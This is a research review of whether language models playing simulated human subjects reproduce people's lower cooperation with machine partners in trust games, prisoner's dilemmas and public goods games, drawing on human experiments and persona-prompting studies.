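# Do language models simulating human subjects reproduce human attitudes toward bots?

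## Simulated subjects, economic games and the machine penalty

Behavioural scientists often study cooperation by having strangers play short games for money. Participants tend to cooperate less when they believe the stranger is a computer program than when they believe it is a person. Researchers call this drop the machine penalty, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, lists it as a recurrent finding. Since 2022 researchers have also run such experiments without people, using simulated subjects: they prompt a language model (a program that produces text by predicting the next word) to answer as a human participant would. The question is whether simulated subjects also cooperate less with a partner that the prompt calls a bot, even though the model playing the human is itself a machine. If they do, a second question is whether the model acquired this tendency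 from the human writing it first learned from or from the later training that made it an assistant.

### The games

The games use small sums and reduce cooperation to one or two decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, mutual cooperation might pay each player $3 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

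The stag hunt is a similar game, but without the temptation to defect on a cooperative partner. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. If a shared stag is worth $4 to each, a hare $2 and a failed stag hunt nothing, a player who expects the partner to choose the stag earns more by choosing it too. Choosing the hare is therefore a sign of doubt about the partner, while defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may only be a sign of greed.

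In the trust game, the first player has $10 and can send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends all $10, the second receives $30 and could return half, leaving each with $15, or keep it all, leaving the first with nothing. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide the money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed split, in which case neither gets anything. People regularly reject low offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

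A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used an online version in which four players each receive 100 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally among the players, so each token put in returns only 0.375 of a token to the player who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 150 tokens. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 212.5 tokens and the others with 112.5 each.

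Participants may therefore play less generously towards a machine for different reasons in different games. In the stag hunt or the trust game, they may expect little cooperation from the machine. That cannot be the reason in the dictator game, where the partner makes no move, but participants may see no point in giving money to something that cannot spend it.

### How a language model comes to stand in for a person

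A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give the example that after "Can you come" a model might rate "home" as likely and "bananas" as unlikely, while after "Can you eat" the order reverses. A persona prompt uses the same mechanism with a longer text. It gives the model a human identity, perhaps with a name, age, job and background, which shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. Below it, the researcher pastes the experiment's instructions, more or less as a human participant would read them, and a question with a fixed set of answers. The model's completion counts as the simulated subject's decision.

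The model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different decisions on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is; at zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Researchers repeat the procedure many times, usually with varying personas, and compare the average decision with the average from the human experiment.

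Argyle and colleagues worked with political surveys and GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. For each real respondent, they assembled a first-person backstory from that person's survey answers (ideology, party, race, sex, income, age) and had the model continue it. In one study, the model listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge such lists, and the judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the model's lists. They named the method silicon sampling. The internet over-represents some kinds of people, and taking the backstories from a nationally representative survey corrects the mix, provided that the model simulates each kind of person accurately. Argyle and colleagues called this condition algorithmic fidelity and claimed to have shown it only for American politics. *The threat of analytic flexibility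 in using large language models* (2025) counts more than 1,300 citations of Argyle and colleagues' paper, many of them presumably from work on other subjects.

Surveys may be easier to simulate than behavior, because people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) made this point in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* and simulated experiments instead. Their prompt for the ultimatum game named two people, such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang, explained the rules, stated that Mr. Wagner was offering $4 of his $10, and ended just before Ms. Huang's decision. They read the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject" directly, for eleven offers and 10,000 pairs of names. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of 2022, acceptance closely followed the human pattern, rare at $0 or $1 and nearly certain from $5 upwards. The smallest models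 accepted at the same rate whatever the offer.

The players' names also affected the results. When offered $2, simulated men accepted from women 60% of the time, and simulated women accepted from men 20% of the time. Human studies of gender in this game disagree, and so large a difference may reflect stereotypes more than behaviour. Still, it shows that a word or two about who the players are can greatly change a simulated subject's decisions, which is relevant to simulations with machine partners.

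The economist John Horton proposed a version for his own field in 2023 under the name *Homo silicus*. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) reports reruns of the experiments on newer models. They include six dictator games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which the dictator picks one of two fixed allocations. In one game, 52% of the human dictators chose an even split of 400 each over an alternative with a larger total. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model play each game 100 times, first with no persona. The models' choices were quite unlike the human ones, as Llama tended to choose selfishly and the other three tended to choose the largest total.

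Horton and colleagues then added one-line personas, each describing a player who cares only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff. With few exceptions, the models acted as their personas implied. No single persona resembles a real population, so the researchers looked for the blend of the three that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best blend was 53% own payoff, 37% total payoff and 10% fairness. They then applied the blends, unchanged, to a different set of games with two stages. The mean squared error against human choices was 0.094, about half the 0.182 for the models without personas.

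This result makes the machine penalty hard to test with simulated subjects. It implies that a model's default behaviour is a poor guide to people and that personas work best when they state a motive. But a persona that stated a dislike of bots would produce the penalty by instruction, so an informative test has to give the simulated subject an ordinary identity and leave its view of machines unstated. Horton and colleagues consider this kind of persona, a bare demographic sketch, less reliable because the model has to work out for itself how a 30-year-old man, for example, would approach the situation and may fall back on caricature. The general problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

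### Why a model might carry human dispositions

Horton and colleagues argue that language models get information about human behaviour in two ways. It comes explicitly from published social science, most of which is in the models' training data, and implicitly from everything else people write when they haggle, complain, review purchases or explain a decision. Their oldest example is a line in Proverbs about a buyer who criticises the goods and then boasts of the purchase. A reader can learn from it that buyers are not always candid, without knowing any theory of bargaining.

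A language model could learn the machine penalty from published experiments or from the large body of writing about chess computers, automated phone lines and robots in films. The source would affect how the model behaves. A model that learned the penalty from the experiments might show it in the textbook games but not in an unfamiliar setting.

There is an obvious objection, which is that models learn from what people say, while the machine penalty is something people do. Horton and colleagues answer that much of the text records actual reasoning and actual choices, such as purchases and ratings. That answer seems stronger for prices than for bots. Shopping leaves a long written trail, and hardly anyone writes down that they sent a computer two dollars less than they would have sent a person. Nor does a published finding automatically turn into behaviour. The Charness and Rabin study is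 almost certainly in the training data of all four models, and without personas they still did not choose as its participants had. (All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulation code, and Horton advises the AI company Anthropic.)

The second question, where any gap comes from, depends on the order in which developers train a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is a base model, which continues documents but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so. The developer may train the model on human-written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers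 score well. Almost everyone uses post-trained models. The GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model, while GPT-4o has gone through both stages.

Post-training can make simulated subjects less like people. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions, including obscure ones such as the melting point of aluminium. With text-davinci-003, a later model than the one in their ultimatum game, most participants answered all ten exactly right. Earlier GPT models did not do this, and Aher and colleagues suspect that the change came from training models to be more truthful.

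### Changing only the label

To isolate the effect of believing that a partner is a machine, researchers vary the partner label, the text that identifies the partner, and keep the partner's behaviour the same. Mutzner and colleagues put three people and one program in each group of four. They labelled the program as a human for 114 participants and as an AI for 122. Under either label, it followed one of three fixed rules: give everything, match the group's previous average, or give nothing. A difference between the two sets of participants would then come from the label or from chance. Comparing a real human partner with a real bot would have mixed the effect of the label with the effect of differences in how people and bots play.

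The outcome of such a design is the label gap:

label gap = average outcome with a human-labelled partner − average outcome with a machine-labelled partner

In an invented example, participants in a trust game send an average of $5.50 to "a human" and $4.30 to "a bot". The difference, or label gap, is $1.20. A positive gap is a machine penalty, and a negative gap means that participants favoured the machine. If simulated subjects send the full $10 to every partner, the gap is zero because they cannot send a human more. This ceiling effect is not evidence that they treat humans and bots equally.

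A simulated population can be wrong about people in general and right about the gap. Write *e*(human) for the amount by which the model's average exceeds the human average under the human label, and *e*(machine) for the same error under the machine label. Then:

model's gap = human gap + *e*(human) − *e*(machine)

If simulated subjects are $2 too generous to everyone, they send $7.50 to humans and $6.30 to bots, and the $1.20 gap remains. If they are $2 too generous to humans and $3.20 too generous to bots, they send $7.50 to both and the penalty disappears. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that errors that average out to zero still distort an estimated effect when they vary with the treatment. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but the resulting estimate was still off by roughly 30%. A model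 whose post-training had made it courteous about AI would make errors that vary with the treatment, because it would exaggerate generosity to bots more than generosity to humans.

Changing only the label is also harder with a model than it looks. The researcher can copy the same partner moves into both prompts, but a prompt leaves most of the situation unstated, and the model may fill it in differently when one word changes. Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* by varying the prices of 40 grocery products in prompts to GPT-4o mini and asking it to fill in other details. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for the price the simulated customer remembered paying last time and the price of the competing product. Simulated purchases first rose with price and then fell, whereas purchases among about 1,000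 human respondents only fell. Swapping "a human" for "an AI" could similarly change who the model assumes is collecting the winnings, or how skilled it assumes the partner is.

Horton and colleagues reply that people fill gaps too, so the problem is generalising from any sparse experiment. That is fair, and some of the machine penalty in human subjects may come from how they fill those gaps. It becomes a problem for simulation when the model fills them differently. Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experimental design, which improved predictions in every model they tested. In a study of attitudes to bots, however, a model told that the label is the treatment can also infer what the researchers expect to find.

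### Four senses of "reproduce"

A claim that simulated subjects reproduce the machine penalty can mean any of four things, each harder to satisfy than the one before.

1. The gap has the same sign: simulated subjects cooperate less with the machine-labelled partner, by whatever amount. This is a weak test, because models also produce effects that people lack. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people came out significant in a model.

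2. The gap has a similar size, preferably in dollars or tokens. Standardised effect sizes, which divide the gap by the spread of individual answers, can mislead here because simulated answers usually vary less than human ones. A gap of $1.20 is 0.4 standard deviations if the amounts have a standard deviation of $3, and 1.2 if it is $1.

3. The spread across individuals is similar as well. An average gap of $1.20 could come from everybody sending a bot $1.20 less, or from one person in four sending $4.80 less while the rest ignore the label. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, asks whether a model's outputs are draws from a population of individuals at all, or closer to a summary of what people are like on average. When Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 judge price rises in the guise of people with different politics, about half of the combinations of price and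 politics gave the same answer 100 times out of 100.

4. The gap responds to the same conditions as the human gap. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes the human penalty as clearest in one-shot games without communication. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, where players saw only the total contribution, any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens in 100. Simulated subjects would have to show the penalty in the first setting and lose it in the second. A model that had merely absorbed the sentence "people cooperate less with machines" might get the sign right, and with luck the size, but it would have no reason to drop the gap where people do.

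## What people do when told their partner is a machine

An algorithm can learn to get a person to cooperate if a game lasts enough rounds. But earlier experiments, recounted by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that this worked only while the person believed the partner was human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported in 2019 that cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew they were playing a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* cites the same study for a trade-off in which being open about the algorithm reduces efficiency.

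The collapse shows that the label matters but doesn't explain why. In a repeated game, players respond to earlier moves and think about their reputations, so many motives could produce the same drop. Karpus and colleagues therefore used one-shot games, in which each participant meets the partner only once.

### One partner, one game

Karpus and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and told each of them that their partner was either another person or an AI. The instructions described the AI as a system being developed to reason similarly to humans. Its behaviour, at least, matched that description, because the researchers had it cooperate as often as human players had in the same position.

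In this version of the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each (a point was worth two cents) or leave the decision to the second player. The second player could then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. First players left the decision to an AI about as often as to a human (78% and 74% of the time, respectively). Among second players, 75% chose the even split when a human had left them the decision, but only 34% did when an AI had. This label gap of 41 percentage points is the largest of any experiment described here.

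The gaps in the other games were smaller. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. The rates were 69% and 56% in Chicken, a related game where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects the partner to defect does better to cooperate. In the stag hunt they were 86% and 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each of these games had about 200 participants, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a drop in cooperation. On the more usual two-sided test, the 13-point gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken would both narrowly miss the 5% threshold, and the evidence for them is far weaker than for the gap in the trust game.

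*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, found a drop in every game it included. Of its 3,552 participants, 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT played on behalf of a real participant, who kept the winnings. In the treatments that disclosed ChatGPT's use, the other player made two decisions, one for if the partner was deciding and one for if ChatGPT was.

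In the trust game, the share of first players who trusted their partner fell from 74% with a human to 62% with ChatGPT. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and in the stag hunt from 76% to 70%. In a coordination game, where players gain by making the same choice, the share who picked the most common option fell from 69% to 60%. Offers in the ultimatum game were about 6% lower, and second players in the trust game returned about 8% less. All of these differences were well beyond chance. Having the same person answer both questions makes the comparison precise, but it also draws attention to the label, and some participants may have felt they should answer the two questions differently.

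Both stag hunt studies found a gap of six points, although Karpus and colleagues reported no significant difference and Dvorak and colleagues reported a clear one. The first study had 205 participants, each deciding once, while the second had more than 1,900 people deciding under both labels. The smaller study probably lacked the statistical power to detect the gap, so it is weak evidence that simulated subjects should show no penalty in the stag hunt.

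The two studies disagree about first players in the trust game, who trusted the AI slightly more than a human in one study and 12 points less in the other. This disagreement matters for explaining why people treat machines differently.

### Giving to a bot, and playing in a group of them

Both studies gave the machine a decision to make, so participants had to think about what it would do. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) removed this complication in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, which covers five studies with 7,917 participants in total. In the main study, a Helper starts with money and a Beneficiary with none. The Helper either splits the money equally or keeps it all. A Punisher sees the choice and can give up a quarter of their own money to make a selfish Helper lose half. Dolan (2023) reports in *Groundbreaking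 psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* that the screen labelled players "MTurk worker" or "Bot" and showed a stylised image of a person or a robot.

Helpers shared with 86% of human Beneficiaries and 59% of bots, a gap of 27 points, or 0.63 standard deviations. As in the dictator game, fear that the bot would defect cannot explain the gap. Nor did participants think the bot's money was meaningless in every sense. In a preliminary study with 299 people, agreement that bots feel a need or desire for money averaged 26 out of 100, but agreement that bots behave as if they wanted it averaged 65. (For humans wanting money, the figure was 83.)

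Other people's reactions also depended on whether the Beneficiary was a human or a bot. Punishers acted against 48% of Helpers who had refused to share with a human and 27% of those who had refused a bot. A fourth player, the Trustor, then decided how much to entrust to the Helper. Sharing with a human raised Trustors' trust by 54 percentage points over not sharing, while sharing with a bot raised it by 36. Most of the difference arose because Trustors were more lenient towards Helpers who had kept everything from a bot, giving them 27% trust, compared with 14% if the Beneficiary was human.

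Makovi and colleagues suggest that people share less with bots partly because sharing with a bot earns them less trust from other humans, and keeping the money brings less punishment. Participants' explanations are consistent with this. When everyone was human, 47% mentioned principles such as morality or ethics, compared with 21% when the Beneficiary was a bot. The machine penalty also depended on the bot's role. When a bot Helper refused to share with a human, Punishers acted against it 42% of the time, which is not reliably different from the 48% for human Helpers.

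Two years later, some of the same researchers studied cooperation in groups. For *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with a multiplier of 1.6. Every player was human. In some groups the researchers told each player that the other three were humans, and in others they falsely said that the other three were machines. Because no bots played, odd play by a bot could not have lowered contributions.

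Participants contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round (95% confidence interval) when they believed the others were machines. Players in other groups who were told that only one or two of the others were machines contributed no differently from those who believed their group was entirely human. This may help explain why Mutzner and colleagues found so little effect of the label, since their groups contained three people and only one program. A person in such a group who gives less to spite or exploit the machine also takes money from two other people.

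### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

In further conditions of the public goods experiment, players could see what each of the others had contributed, and in some they could also pay to reward or punish them. The gap persisted when players had only this information (1.5 to 5.8 tokens), when they could also reward (2.2 to 5.9) and when they could also punish (1.0 to 4.2). When they could do both, the interval ran from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens, so there was no longer good evidence of a gap. The interval does not rule out a gap of up to 2.3 tokens, however, which is not far below the baseline range.

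The researchers developed their explanation after seeing the data and call it exploratory. Players who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little would still earn a reward. Players with supposedly human partners kept their contributions steady. The testing stopped once punishment was also possible, although players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the threat of punishment may have mattered more than its use.

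Uncertainty about the partner had a similar effect in the ChatGPT experiment. In one set of treatments, participants could hand their decisions to ChatGPT without the other player finding out. They did so 41% of the time, and they expected others to do it too. Dvorak and colleagues summarised behaviour with an index of how each player's decisions affected earnings. The index was 0.69 for decisions towards a known human and 0.71 towards an unknown partner. When the partner had openly delegated to ChatGPT it was 0.63, compared with 0.71 when the partner in the same treatment had not. If people had weighted these last two values by the delegation rate, the index for an unknown partner would have been about 0.68, so they seem to have treated the unknown partner as a person.

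Dvorak and colleagues let some participants personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their own character, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, so that its decisions would be more like theirs. Partners who knew about the personalisation treated ChatGPT no better. People who had already used ChatGPT did not show a significantly smaller penalty, but older participants and those who considered AI trustworthy did.

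Nationality mattered more. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the 2021 study. They translated the original instructions and otherwise changed only the currency. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with humans 41% of the time and with the AI 42% of the time. In the trust game, 66% of second players in Japan chose the even split with a human and 56% with the AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States.

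This result went against the researchers' prediction that the Japanese would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less. It still leaves room for a modest Japanese penalty, because a ten-point gap is not significant in a sample of this size, and a real gap that large would often fail to reach significance. There is better evidence that the two countries differ, at least in the trust game and in the two games combined. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the estimate was too uncertain to establish a difference between the countries among players who expected cooperation.

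After the game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues mention the familiar idea that Japanese religious traditions allow objects to have souls, but they also cite a review that found people in Japan and Korea perceive robots less positively than Westerners do. A comparison of two countries cannot show which cultural difference is responsible. In a simulation, a persona from Osaka and a persona from Ohio should not show the same gap.

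#### Partners that can talk

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a partner before playing a prisoner's dilemma, then repeated this with a new partner. The researchers told them truthfully whether each partner was a human or a machine. The machines were language model agents with one of three personas. The cooperative agent tried to help the human, the selfish one pursued only its own payoff, and the fair one balanced the human's interests with its own, slightly favoring itself.

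Participants cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other humans (0.11 standard deviations less, which could be chance). They cooperated clearly less with the selfish agents, by 0.97 standard deviations, and, more surprisingly, also less with the cooperative agents, by 0.52. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, while the fair agents, with whom people cooperated most, occasionally broke them. Wang and colleagues argue that the fair agents established cooperation as a norm and the cooperative ones did not. The agents also differed in what they wrote, so the experiment does not show that broken promises make people cooperate.

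The more recent experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* tested 234 participants in two British university laboratories between March and June 2026. They played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Their partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and they were told in the instructions that it was a chatbot. Without chat, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%.

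Another group of participants chatted with a person before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, so the penalty was, if anything, reversed. The difference was borderline statistically significant and faded in the last three games. Participants also seemed to use different strategies. With a human, they most often played tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and with the AI they most often cooperated whatever happened. These strategies are hard to tell apart when cooperation is high, since both cooperate until somebody defects.

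These results do not establish that conversation removes the machine penalty. No group played another human without chat, so the study did not measure the penalty without chat. The no-chat sessions also took place in Birmingham and the single-conversation sessions in Lancaster, although the researchers consider the two student populations comparable. GPT-5.2 was also an unusually cooperative partner. It opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more and rarely defected first, so participants had good reason to trust it by the later games.

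The same reservation applies to the fair agents, because in both studies the partner's conduct changed along with the label. These experiments show that people can cooperate as much with a well-behaved, talkative machine as with a person, but not that they stopped caring about the label.

### Distrust or exploitation

Karpus and colleagues began with two hypotheses about why people might defect against a machine. The first was distrust, in which people expect the machine to defect and so have a reason to defect first. The second, which they called algorithm exploitation, was that people expect the machine to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. Someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may have either motive, and choices alone often cannot show which, so the researchers asked participants to predict their partner's choice.

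The American participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% predicted that a human would cooperate and 52% that the AI would, a difference that could be due to chance. In Chicken, the figures were 67% and 70%. Among those who predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. In the trust game, the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so the 41-point gap there cannot come from distrust.

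People might still exploit machines because they want to beat them, and Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt to check. A player who chooses the hare while the partner goes for the stag earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. People who want to beat the machine should choose the hare more often with an AI than with a human. Cooperation was only slightly lower with an AI, so the researchers concluded that people exploit machines to earn more rather than to win. The larger study found a reliable six-point drop, which weakens this argument a little, although distrust would also produce such a drop.

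A harsher test had 326 participants. The first player can end the game or pass. The second player can then take a safe payoff or pass the move back, which risks that payoff for no additional gain. If the move comes back, the first player chooses between an even split and taking everything. At the start, 86% of first players passed with a human partner and 91% with an AI, which suggests that they expected kindness from both. At the last step, 43% repaid a kind human with the even split and 22% repaid a kind AI. Only about 50 people in each condition reached that step, so the percentages are rough. Those who took everything from the AI felt much less guilty than those who took it from a person.

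It is less clear why people feel free to exploit a machine. They may think that a machine cannot be hurt, or they may not mind ending up richer than a machine. Karpus and colleagues are interested in another possibility, that people see human cooperation as a sacrifice made after weighing selfish wishes against shared ones. People would then see a program that cooperates because someone designed it to as having given up nothing, and feel that they owe it nothing in return.

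Distrust played a larger part in the ChatGPT experiment. Dvorak and colleagues' index of belief in the other player's kindness was 0.66 for humans and 0.61 for ChatGPT, and participants afterwards rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. This fits well with the lower trust shown by first players, who lose money if their partner defects. But second players also returned less to ChatGPT after it had trusted them, and participants reported less concern about equality when the AI decided. Distrust does not explain either result, so both motives seem to have affected behavior.

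The studies described the AI differently, but that may not explain why their results disagree. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like humans, which may have encouraged optimism, while Dvorak and colleagues named a product that people had used or read about. However, when Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game with a shorter description that did not mention how the AI reasoned, participants still did not expect less cooperation from it. The arrival of ChatGPT between the studies may have changed what people expect of an AI, but no experiment here compares the two periods directly.

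Who receives the machine's money may matter too. When a real participant stood to lose, second players returned only about 8% less to ChatGPT, whereas the corresponding gap in the earlier study was very large. The two studies used different scales, so this comparison is only suggestive. Another replication by Karpus and colleagues is some evidence against the idea, because people still exploited the AI in the trust game when told it was earning money for the institution it represented. But an institution may be too remote to make people feel much guilt.

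Wang and colleagues' survey more clearly supports the exploitation explanation. Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners but cooperated with them less, so a lack of trust can't explain the difference. When participants guessed how others had treated these agents, some expected exploitation and others expected people to return the kindness. Participants generally expected defection with the selfish agents, and cooperated with them least of all. People who are told their partner is a machine can therefore cooperate less either to exploit it or because they distrust it, depending on how it behaves.

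In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. If everyone expects everyone else to reason perfectly, all three choose zero. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share choosing zero rose from 4% to 15%.

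The title claims more about cooperation than the study supports. Of the 11 people who chose zero against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way there, and four said they expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize. Four people are not much evidence of a general belief, and the game doesn't reward cooperation. The wording also called the opponents "advanced" twice, which may have suggested the other belief, that they reason well. Both models had actually chosen 50. The study does show that people may change their behaviour towards a machine because they think it is clever, without distrusting or exploiting it.

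Exploitation is better supported than distrust in the United States, because it predicts the large gaps that appear when people already know the machine has cooperated. Distrust probably adds to the penalty when people must take a risk on ChatGPT. Neither explains why people share less with a bot that makes no decision, and Makovi and colleagues' account of reputation and norms fits that result better. A simulated subject could show the right gap in a prisoner's dilemma for the wrong reason, for example by defecting out of a fear of AI that the human participants did not have.

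### Which gap to copy

Researchers can describe a machine partner in different ways. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas, all against GPT-4 Turbo. They introduced it as a human in one game, a program that followed rules written by experts in another, and a language model in the third. The declared identity affected most of the cooperative behaviours they measured. The sample is small, but the design shows how much a researcher's choice between "bot", "AI" and "ChatGPT" can matter.

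The gap between how people treat human and machine partners varies with the game, the wording and the country, from 41 points against the machine to roughly 8 points in its favour, so there is no single human result for a model to reproduce. Anyone claiming that simulated subjects reproduce the machine penalty needs to name the human experiment used for comparison and use that experiment's label for the partner in the prompt. The table below lists the main candidate experiments.

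| Study | Game | How the instructions described the machine | Gap | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, 2021 (United States) | Trust game, second player | AI under development to reason like humans | 41 points | No gap among first players, who have nothing to exploit |
| Karpus and colleagues, 2021 (United States) | Prisoner's dilemma | Same | 13 points | 6 points, not significant, in the stag hunt |
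| Karpus and colleagues, 2025 (Japan) | Trust game, second player; prisoner's dilemma | Same, in Japanese | 10 points; −1 point (neither significant) | Country; guilt about exploiting an AI |
| Makovi and colleagues, 2023 | Sharing, with a Punisher watching | "Bot", against "MTurk worker" | 27 points | Role: no reliable gap in punishing a selfish bot |
| Makovi and colleagues, 2025 | Public goods, 20 rounds | Other three players are machines (untrue) | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens | No clear gap with rewards and punishments together, or with only one or two "machines" |
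| Dvorak and colleagues | Trust game, first player; prisoner's dilemma; stag hunt | ChatGPT decides for another participant | 12, 7 and 6 points | No drop when the partner is unknown |
| Wang and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma with messages | Intelligent machine | 0.97 (selfish), 0.52 (cooperative) and 0.11 (fair, not significant) standard deviations | The agent's persona |
| *Playing Against the Machine* | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, chat before every round | AI chatbot powered by a large language model | About −8 points (borderline) | Chat raises cooperation with the AI; no human comparison without chat |

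## Economic games played by models with human personas

A fair test of the machine penalty in a simulated subject needs a persona with no stated opinion of machines and a partner who is labeled human in some trials and machine in others. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) meets both conditions. The paper mainly examines whether models trust strangers the way people do and compares human and machine partners only briefly, but that comparison is the most direct evidence on this report's question.

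### The personas and the game

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 53 personas from a template that asked for a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The paper lists five as examples, including Emily Johnson, an introverted 28-year-old software engineer in New York whose parents are both teachers, and Jamal Thompson, a 32-year-old police officer in Los Angeles with two older sisters. None of the five states an opinion of machines, so the descriptions don't instruct the model to dislike bots. The five are a flattering sample of people, though. All are devoted to their work, and their descriptions use words like "compassionate", "brave" and "visionary".

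The prompt followed the biography with an instruction to "completely forget that you are an ai model" and to be the character, a human being. It then described the trust game, with a $10 stake and an anonymous partner. The measure of trust was the average number of dollars sent.

Xie and colleagues had the model write out each persona's beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing how much to give, because they wanted evidence that the amounts were not random. They borrowed this scheme from the design of software agents. One GPT-4 persona stated a strong belief in human goodness and gave all $10. Another, an analyst, hoped for reciprocity but knew nothing about the other player, and gave $5.

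The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and several versions of GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, and three sizes of Vicuna, an open model made by fine-tuning Llama on people's conversations with ChatGPT. All date from 2022 or 2023. Xie and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the answers. With no label on the partner, GPT-4 sent $6.92 on average, compared with $5.97 for people in an earlier experiment.

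### What the models sent

In the labelled versions, the partner was either "a real person" or "a complicated LLM" (large language model). Most of the models sent more to the person. The table shows the averages, in dollars, for nine models from an earlier draft of the paper. The last column is the label gap, which could be off by as much as ten cents because the labelled amounts are rounded to the nearest ten cents.

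| Model | No label | "A real person" | "A complicated LLM" | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.92 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.40 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Vicuna-33b | 4.25 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 13b | 5.39 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Vicuna-13b | 6.21 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5.89 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 70b | 5.35 | 5.2 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 3.55 | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
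| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 4.09 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.3 |

In their text, Xie and colleagues give the example of Vicuna-33b. Its personas sent $4.25 of a $10 stake when they knew nothing about the partner. They sent about $0.35 more when the partner was labeled human and about $0.85 less when it was labeled a machine, so the machine received about $1.20, or roughly a quarter, less than the human.

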